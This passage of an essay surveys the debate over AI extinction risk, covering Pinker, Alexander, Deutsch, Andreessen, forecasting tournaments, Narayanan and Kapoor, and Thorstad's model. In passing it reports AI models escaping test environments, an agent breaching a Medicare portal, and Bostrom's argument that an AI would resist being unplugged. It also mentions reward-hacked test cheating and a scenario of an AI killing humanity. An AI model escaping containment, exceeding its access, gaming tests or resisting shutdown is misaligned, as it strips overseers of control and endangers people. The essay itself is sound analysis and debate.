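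*Enlightenment Now* supports this with research showing that people think critics who attack a book are more competent than those who praise it. In the classic experiment, "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile showed people excerpts from favourable and hostile book reviews that had been published and asked what they thought of the reviewers. They rated the hostile reviewers as more intelligent, competent and expert, but less likeable, even when independent judges had found the favourable review better and more forceful.

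Amabile studied book reviews, so applying the effect to predictions about civilisation is a guess, though a reasonable one. If the effect does extend that far, it is a reason to be less impressed by the reputations of people who forecast disaster. It isn't a reason to think the disaster less likely, since a forecaster can be admired for a prediction and still be right. Pinker might benefit from the effect too, because his November essay is a hostile review of other people's forecasts.

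People who worry about these risks do not always get much respect either. In September, Alexander accused Pinker on X of claiming, or boosting others who claimed, that people are "only scared of AI because we're male" and that they are paranoid. Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Alexander then called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

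Pinker had raised the matter of sex years before, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he found it "telling" that many prophets of technology never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. This explains a belief by the kind of person who holds it, though it doesn't insult anyone by name. The machines could still be dangerous even if the explanation were correct.

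### Whether intelligence is a single quantity of power

Pinker's main objection to AI doom is that it misunderstands intelligence. In the 2018 chapter, he complains that people imagine intelligence as an elixir that animals have a little of, humans have more of, and a future machine will have enough of to do anything. He thinks it is "a contraption of gadgets", each of which solves some problems and not others. A computer can simulate the climate without being able to charm a date. Acquiring knowledge is also slow, because it requires testing explanations against the world, one subject at a time. Even a machine that had read the whole internet would not know whether an untested drug works.

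Alexander replied that his argument requires much less than Pinker supposes, only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will be more intelligent than people. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but said nobody has a compelling reason to think it will stop just short of the human level. He also pointed out that Pinker had doubted further progress several times since 2019, and that the models had kept improving.

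Alexander then offered evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and primates, and something like it in birds. Alexander says the same is true of AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and political forecasts, often without specific training for those tasks.

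This is good evidence against wholly separate gadgets but weaker evidence for a single underlying quantity, because each generation of models usually has more data and computing power than the last, which could improve many separate abilities at once. The distinction hardly matters for Alexander's argument, since a machine whose gadgets all improve together can still outdo people at most things. In 2018 Pinker described each AI system as an "idiot savant" with little ability to handle problems it was not set up to solve. That description no longer fits systems that write essays and software and, as Alexander points out, have recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

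Pinker's point about experiments is more convincing. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a faster chip for itself but still needs a factory, energy, materials and specialised equipment to make it. This is a strong reason to doubt that a machine could become all-powerful overnight.

It is a weaker reason to doubt a gradual takeover. The November essay opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty while it waits to act against humans. It covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Pinker finds such stories preposterous, but by then this AI has the factories that Naam's AI lacks. Robbins describes the remaining disagreement as one about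 people. Pinker thinks AI's need for chips and electricity from humans is insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects humans to hand over control.

### Whether a clever machine would want power

Pinker also argues from the nature of intelligence that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He says humans like to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped them, and that engineers could design a machine without that desire. He compares the fear of AI to a fear that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize cattle.

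People who worry about AI mostly agree that intelligence and goals are separate. Bostrom has long argued that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that nobody can count on its goals being good. He adds that having more resources and staying switched on would help with nearly any goal. A machine whose only goal was to win a chess tournament would have a reason to stop people from unplugging it halfway through, even without an evolved love of power. Alexander also holds, as Robbins reports, that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended. If trainers reward a model for passing tests, it may learn to cheat.

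In the chapter, Pinker calls stories of accidental destruction self-refuting. In the usual example, an AI asked for paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people. Pinker objects that such a machine would have to be brilliant enough to rearrange matter, yet too stupid to see what its owner meant. He is right that understanding what people mean is part of intelligence, but his own distinction between thinking and wanting undermines the argument. A swindler can understand what his victim wants and not care, and a machine could likewise understand an instruction perfectly and still pursue whatever goal its training had given it.

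Pinker also doubted that people clever enough to build such a machine would give it control of the universe without testing it. He wrote that none of the AI programs of 2018 had "made a move toward taking over the lab". This is less reassuring after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of test environments and into real computer systems. The breakouts show that a test can itself go wrong, though they do not prove that the models were seeking power.

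### Whether talk of doom makes AI less safe

By the autumn of 2026, Pinker was putting more weight on AI's real dangers. The subtitle of his open letter says that these dangers are real and that "doomerism may be counterproductive". "Doomer" is slang, usually insulting, for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. The subtitle of the November essay also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

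The two men are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins finds that both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and that neither wants to ban it now. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they cause. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and he thinks that if alignment research falls short, the alternative is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

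The choice of safeguards depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a good reason to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice. It works less well for disasters much larger than the company, because a firm can't lose more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability can satisfy someone who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy, but probably not someone who gives it even a 2% chance.

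After an OpenAI agent breached a portal belonging to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that doomerism backfires. In Korman's view, the real danger from AI is mundane, and the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse. This could well happen at a company that studied hypothetical minds while neglecting its passwords. But much of the work on the two dangers overlaps. Limiting which systems an agent can reach and recording what it does there both protect patients' files from a careless agent, and would also be an early defence against a hostile one.

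The history of the AI companies may be better evidence for Pinker's side. People who feared dangerous AI helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, hoping to develop the technology more carefully than others would. The two companies now compete in the race that Coxon described when he resigned. If the founders' fear helped to start that race, it may have increased the danger they were worried about. This counts against building the technology as a response to the fear, but less against Alexander's proposals, which would slow the race.

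### Deutsch on problems and knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch makes a more general argument, which Pinker borrows from. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by someone with the right knowledge. If the laws of nature do not make an evil unavoidable, it persists only because people do not yet know how to remove it. Deutsch calls the idea that insufficient knowledge causes all evils the principle of optimism. Pinker quotes Deutsch's example of early humans who died of cold partly because they did not know how to make a fire from the materials lying under them.

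Deutsch also argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say exactly what a future discovery will be would already have made it. Astronomers can predict a planet's orbit from a good theory, but the state of civilisation in 2100 depends on ideas nobody has had yet, so he calls forecasts about it prophecy. He criticises the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Someone making a similar forecast in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because no one knew that either was possible.

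He concludes from this that trying to avoid danger is a poor general strategy, because unforeseen problems will keep arriving and only a society that creates knowledge quickly can solve them. He rejects "blind optimism", which means proceeding as if nothing could go wrong. He also rejects the precautionary principle, which he calls "blind pessimism" because it means avoiding everything not known to be safe. So the pessimism he alleges is mainly a policy. He also objects to gloomy forecasts as prophecy, an objection that applies equally to confident forecasts that all will be well.

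The argument doesn't show that people will survive, since a soluble problem can kill them before they solve it, as happened to the people in Deutsch's example. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and there is still no country with a reliable defence against a large attack. Perhaps somebody will invent one, but until then everyone depends on the missiles not being launched.

It also doesn't show that preparation is useless. Preparing for a danger usually means learning about it, which is what Deutsch recommends. Astronomers who track asteroids are acquiring knowledge that could one day save a city or a species, and Pinker praises such work in the same article in which he mocks the prophets of doom. Cancelling asteroid surveys on the grounds that problems are soluble would misread both writers.

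Deutsch's case against stopping technological development altogether is much stronger. A civilisation that gave up new technology would remain exposed to every asteroid and disease it had not yet learned to handle. Bostrom agrees, and counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. It is harder to judge intermediate measures, such as delaying one technology for five years while researchers work on its dangers.

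The unpredictability of knowledge is a real objection to slowing down a field, because officials cannot know what they are giving up. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while experimenting with electrical discharges in glass tubes, and a ministry looking for better ways to set bones would have been unlikely to fund him. But officials also cannot know what will happen if they let a field advance unchecked. And a delay need not reduce total knowledge, because scientists who are not building a more powerful system can study the existing ones instead.

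Deutsch argues that open societies, which welcome criticism, learn faster than their enemies and can stay ahead of them. That is plausible when defence is about as easy as attack and the losers of one round survive to learn from it. Learning faster does not help much if the first serious accident kills everyone. Anyone who proposes a pause should still have to explain what people would learn during it that they could not learn otherwise, because if they learned nothing extra, the danger would be just as great when the pause ended.

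### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI, lists Deutsch as one of his "patron saints" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. Under the heading "The Enemy", he writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

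Andreessen's charge is broader than Pinker's or Deutsch's. He accuses the people who use these terms of opposing technology itself, and he says the precautionary principle would have prevented virtually all progress since humans first harnessed fire. The accusation fits some critics of industrial society, but it fits Bostrom poorly because he wants technology developed to its physical limits. Andreessen's list of "patron saints" also includes Bertrand Russell, who spent years warning that nuclear weapons could end the human race.

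Andreessen had argued in an essay that June that expecting AI to decide to kill people is a category error, because software is not alive and wants nothing. This argument is close to Pinker's and has the same weakness, since a program can act on a goal without having feelings. In the manifesto he adds the moral argument that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

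Delaying advanced AI does have a downside, and people who propose a pause should account for it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of a world population of eight billion. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. A year's delay would still save more lives than it lost on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even without counting future generations. If the delay led to a more realistic one million deaths, the threshold would be about 0.0125 points. Nobody knows whether a year's delay would reduce the risk by either amount, or at all. But Andreessen can call delay murder only if he is already confident that the risk is negligible, and his general faith in technology does not establish that.

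### "Doomer" as a political word

American officials took up similar language in 2025. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He objected to a policy of caution and said little about the probability of disaster.

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X in August 2025, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." He said doomers had predicted that one leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence, whereas the leading models had turned out to perform about equally well. Evidence can at least test that forecast. But similar scores in one summer could not show what would happen once AI was doing more of the research itself. Close competition between companies also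 has its own dangers, and Coxon's warning a year later was about a race.

That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. This is not an accusation of pessimism in any usual sense, because a company that exaggerates a danger for profit does not expect the worst. Critics who call the same people both doomers and cynical marketers are being inconsistent, since the first charge assumes the fear is sincere and the second assumes it is not.

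In January 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said on the podcast *No Priors* that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". He argued that constant talk of the end of the world scares people away from investing in AI, including in work that would make it safer. Like Pinker, he was saying that the message is harmful however likely a catastrophe is. He also has an obvious financial interest in encouraging AI investment, because Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI.

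The accusations about motives multiplied after Coxon resigned. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of posts on X claiming that people who warn about AI belong to a paid campaign run for left-wing groups or the big AI companies. Johnston thinks industry insiders and political groups are amplifying these claims because they want AI left unregulated, and writes that the arguments have swayed several politicians and the White House. He also acknowledges that well-funded groups are spreading the warnings. Funding is a reason to check a message carefully, but both messages have it, so the sceptics and the worriers would each have to check their own side's claims too.

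## Other objections to giving these risks priority

Many critics of the warnings about AI have no particular faith in technology. Some think AI is already doing serious damage, and that talk of extinction distracts from that damage or makes AI companies richer. Others say nobody knows the probabilities well enough to base policy on them. Two scholars who want more research on existential risk complain that the field is too fond of technology, which is almost the opposite of Andreessen's complaint.

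### Extinction and present harms

In the week after Coxon resigned, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX all called for AI development to slow down. Writing for The Intercept, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found it suspicious that industry leaders were talking about the end of the world just after people across the political spectrum had begun to oppose data centres and AI in classrooms. Lennard thought it a waste of time to speculate about whether they meant it, and argued that either way such talk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms".

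Marcus also thinks AI is already causing harm, and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. He guesses that people worried about doom have raised close to a billion dollars, if not more, and says that none of the safety work they funded has produced a working solution to the core problem.

The complaint is at least three years old. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk from AI had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time of the British government's AI summit in November 2023. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and discuss the risks AI poses today.

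Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

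Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
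|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
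| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction made people take it more seriously and mostly did not change their other worries. In June, participants in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. One result from May fits the diversion objection. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with a larger sample.

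*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Her caution is right, because the experiments measured the opinions of people who had just read five headlines. Lennard and Marcus worry about legislators and donors, whose time and money are limited. A survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a senator with time for one hearing has to pick a subject, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Hoes and Gilardi did not study hearings, bills or grants. Neither Lennard nor Marcus provides the evidence needed to show that diversion happens there, which is evidence of what legislators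 and donors would otherwise have done. For example, a donor who gave up on AI safety might fund malaria nets rather than research on biased hiring software.

Lennard's own examples count slightly against the objection. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Opposition to data centres and classroom AI still grew, though it might have grown faster without the statement.

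Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the subject is closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. Coxon's posts reached a huge audience ten months later, but that doesn't show that readers would join a campaign.

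The two kinds of worry can also lead to the same demand. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings as an argument against them. It also questions why private firms should have so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction.

### Warnings from the companies themselves

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He finds it odd that the resignation of Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, caused such a panic, since Coxon was repeating claims that others had made for years. Ball thinks the companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand, and that journalists therefore treat those men as the authorities on what the inventions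 will do. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only say "Wow. Oh my god" when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the programme that a risk of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable".

A week later, Alexander (2026) answered the cruder versions of this charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. One is that the companies' warnings are advertising, because they imply that an AI capable of killing everyone must be good enough for office work. Another is that the companies want newspapers to write about extinction instead of plagiarism or water use. The most popular is that they want rules that only large, well-connected firms can meet.

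Alexander replies that many worried experts have no company to promote. He cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hinton is a less clear example than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

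The dates are Alexander's best evidence. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he wanted rival organisations to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how they could raise more money and win.

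This evidence makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the fear to sell a product. It is weaker against Ball, who thinks industry leaders have come to believe their own myth. But the dates are a problem for Ball, because Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* he mentions, was writing about the danger before today's AI companies existed. The industry took over the extinction story from people like Bostrom, though it may have drawn much more attention to it.

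Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, accepts that the fear is old and motivated many of the laboratories' founders, but notes that the public is hearing about its urgency just as the companies prepare to list their shares on the stock market. Lennard reports that AI stocks fell that week, so if the warnings were meant to raise share prices, they did not work at first.

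Marcus accepts that people at the companies are sincere, but says investors put in billions more every time someone announces that AI will kill us all. He doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of better models and growing sales, which would have attracted investors anyway. Still, sincere people can profit from a warning. A locksmith who talks about burglars sells more locks, so a householder has reason to ask the police how many burglaries there have been. Similarly, the AI companies' financial interest is a good argument for outside testing and for public access to their safety evidence.

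### Probabilities nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed Pinker's complaint about numbers in much more detail. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that the risk is, say, 10%.

One objection is that estimates of existential risk from AI rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". Insurers can use past accidents involving similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Asteroid risk can be estimated from theory. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory covers how AI will progress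 or how governments will respond to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's good record gives us very little reason to trust their judgement about rare disasters. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the true risk of some catastrophe is one in a million, that forecaster overstates it by a factor of 10,000.

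This error would hardly show in the forecasters' scores. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred falls below 1%, and the error barely worsens the score on those events. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, the two forecasters' average scores differ by roughly the square of 1%, or one in ten thousand. Luck makes scores vary far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

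These figures are for two forecasters who answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, though that is still far more than anyone has made.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People who go into AI research tend to believe that AI will change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says an event is impossible and then sees it happen, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low. They think the burden of proof lies with those who would restrict other people's freedom.

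People would interpret even a reliable estimate differently. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

### The persuasion tournament

The most careful attempt to produce better numbers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range predictions. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Alexander's blog, the organisers offered prize money for accuracy and had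 the groups argue with each other, expecting knowledge and skill together to produce agreement.

Hardly anyone changed their mind. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as evidence that the numbers have no firm basis. If the numbers had to be used, they preferred the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters predict better than experts.

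That preference now looks less justified. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. On that and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

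The scoring doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. A person can expect AI to improve quickly and also expect people to keep control of it. Experts may also be too optimistic about progress in their own field, and for AI the more optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

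The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple forecast of no change. The Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks. So far, the tournament gives no good reason to trust one group's extinction estimate over the other's.

### Choosing policies without a number

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, let alone that they would make things worse, as the essay also asserts. Someone who thought the risk equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should plan for the average, about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that this average is itself a guess, but so is an assumption that the risk is tiny.

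Another reader raised a difficulty that affects all cost-benefit calculations about AI, including Shulman and Thornley's. To know what a policy is worth, a government needs to know the risk without it. Astronomers can easily calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies already work on making their systems controllable, partly because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster who puts the risk at 3% may be assuming a great deal of this work or very little, and seldom says which.

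In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose making policy without relying on the probabilities. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. Their general strategy, which they call resilience, is to prepare to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. It includes early-warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks, all of which most people who fear extinction would support.

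Narayanan and Kapoor object to what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for instance by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They think this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems with the same flaws, much as computer worms once spread easily because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They would rather cautiously promote open models, although they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That is a problem by their own standard, because the policy could do great harm if they are wrong about superintelligence.

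Resilience also has a limit when the danger is extinction, since recovery depends on somebody surviving. The same essay places the risks of AI mainly in its deployment, meaning its use in the world, rather than its development. But the breakouts of summer 2026 happened while companies were testing their models, so development has turned out to be riskier than the essay suggests.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that criminals could use AI to attack schools, hospitals and power grids. But they argue that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because freely available models are only that far behind the best ones. They would rather put the effort into finding and repairing weak points and screening orders for synthetic DNA, though they admit that the American government has done little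 of this so far. A few months could be valuable if defenders used them well, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say about proposals to test models before release.

Their objection therefore doesn't apply to much of what dedicated attention would involve. It counts against laws that stop people from building or sharing AI, but hardly at all against funding research.

### Too fond of technology

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think scholars have already made the case for studying existential risk, but they object to the reasons and methods that dominate the field. They call these the "techno-utopian approach", which they trace to Bostrom and find in most of the field's popular books, including Ord's.

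The approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in changing human beings into something longer-lived and more capable. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible in the universe, no matter who has it. Strong longtermists hold that some choices matter more for their effects on the distant future than for their effects on people alive now. Together these beliefs imply that humanity has an overwhelming duty to reach a future with very advanced technology.

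Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share these beliefs, or would agree with Bostrom that a billion fair and sustainable years without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they think it is dangerous for a small, wealthy group to decide for everyone which risks to take.

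Cremer and Kemp also think the approach distorts the field's advice. If new technology is the main danger, the obvious question is how to stop the dangerous parts, yet Bostrom and others treat this as close to impossible and propose building safer technologies first. Cremer and Kemp give a counterexample from the Vietnam War, when the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned the military use of such techniques, and research on them seems to have declined.

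Measures against extinction can themselves be dangerous, a problem Cremer and Kemp call "response risk". The threat of nuclear war persuaded Americans to let one person, the president, order a nuclear attack. In a 2019 paper on technologies that could destroy civilisation, Bostrom discussed making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that officials could stop anyone building a weapon of mass destruction, but a dictator could use the same system to suppress opponents.

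Critics also object that the field studies lists of hazards and neglects what makes people vulnerable to them. Cremer and Kemp write that researchers who look only for a single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They recommend borrowing from research on natural disasters, which considers how exposed and vulnerable people are as well as the hazard itself. On that view, a moderate volcanic eruption could do more damage than a larger one if it hit something the world's infrastructure depended on. Benthall applies a simple version of this approach to AI, multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

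These criticisms apply more to Bostrom than to others who want dedicated attention for these risks. Shulman and Thornley count only what present-day Americans would pay for their own safety, so their case doesn't depend on any of the three beliefs. The charge that the field refuses to consider stopping a technology has also quickly become outdated, since Alexander is now willing to consider a permanent ban on AI smarter than people. More democracy wouldn't necessarily mean less spending either, since the typical participant in Coleman and colleagues' survey wanted spending on preventing extinction to be far higher than it is now. Cremer and Kemp themselves expect citizens to be more cautious than their governments, and mention complaints that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

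Pinker accuses people who worry about extinction of pessimism, while Cremer and Kemp accuse many of the same people of utopianism. These criticisms can both be right if Pinker's is about forecasts, because someone like Bostrom can hope for a magnificent future and still see a high chance of disaster first. But someone with that hope doesn't fit Andreessen's description of an enemy of technology. Cremer and Kemp come closer to it because they would consider giving up some technologies for good, but they distrust the field's high estimates of the risk from AI.

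## Why the largest claims for priority depend on hope about the future

Many longtermists believe both that humanity could have an immense future and that it may well destroy itself this century. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that, contrary to intuition, higher risk usually makes prevention less valuable, because there is less to gain by surviving the present if the future also looks dangerous. He grants longtermists their moral assumptions, so insisting that future people matter doesn't answer his argument. He uses "pessimism" to mean only a forecast that existential risk this century is very high, for instance 20%.

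### When the danger never ends

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, the next as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

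Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. Getting through this century is worth v for the century itself plus an expected v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, which adds up to v/r. The cut raises the chance of getting through by fr, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

| Risk in every century | Expected future | After halving this century's risk | Gain |
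|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 4.5v | 0.5v |
| 2% | 49v | 49.5v | 0.5v |

Halving a 20% risk of extinction is ten times as likely to prevent extinction as halving a 2% risk. But the future it saves is worth only a tenth as much on average, because something else will probably end that future soon.

Half a century of human existence is still worth a great deal, but far less than Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, which assumes that humanity lasts a billion years. If the risk is 20% a century, the chance of lasting even a thousand years is about one in nine. Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives. With a billion lives in each century and a constant 20% risk, the same reduction is worth about 50 lives.

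In this version, pessimism doesn't change the value of cutting the risk by a given fraction, but it lowers the value of cutting it by a given number of percentage points. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v when it is 20%. Comparing fractions is probably fairer to pessimists, since a tenth of a point should be easier to remove from a large risk than from a small one.

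Several changes to the model raise the value of reducing risk without helping pessimists much. In *High risk, low reward*, the 2023 version of the paper, Thorstad supposes that the Nth century from now is worth N² times as much as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth 4.5v if the risk is 20% per century and almost 50,000v if it is 0.2%. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by 10% in every century is worth only five-ninths of v when the risk starts at 20%.

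The exception is exponential growth in value. At 20% risk a century, the expected value of the future has no upper limit if each century is worth at least 25% more than the last, which is slow growth by modern economic standards. Thorstad replies that such growth can't continue for ever. If income per person grew at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries, and somebody a million times richer than their neighbour isn't a million times better off. This is a good answer to endless growth, but if value doubled every century for only twenty centuries, the expected value of the future would still be more than 30,000v. Pessimists could rely on that, but only if they believe a century of human life can become a million times as valuable as it is now.

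### When the danger is short

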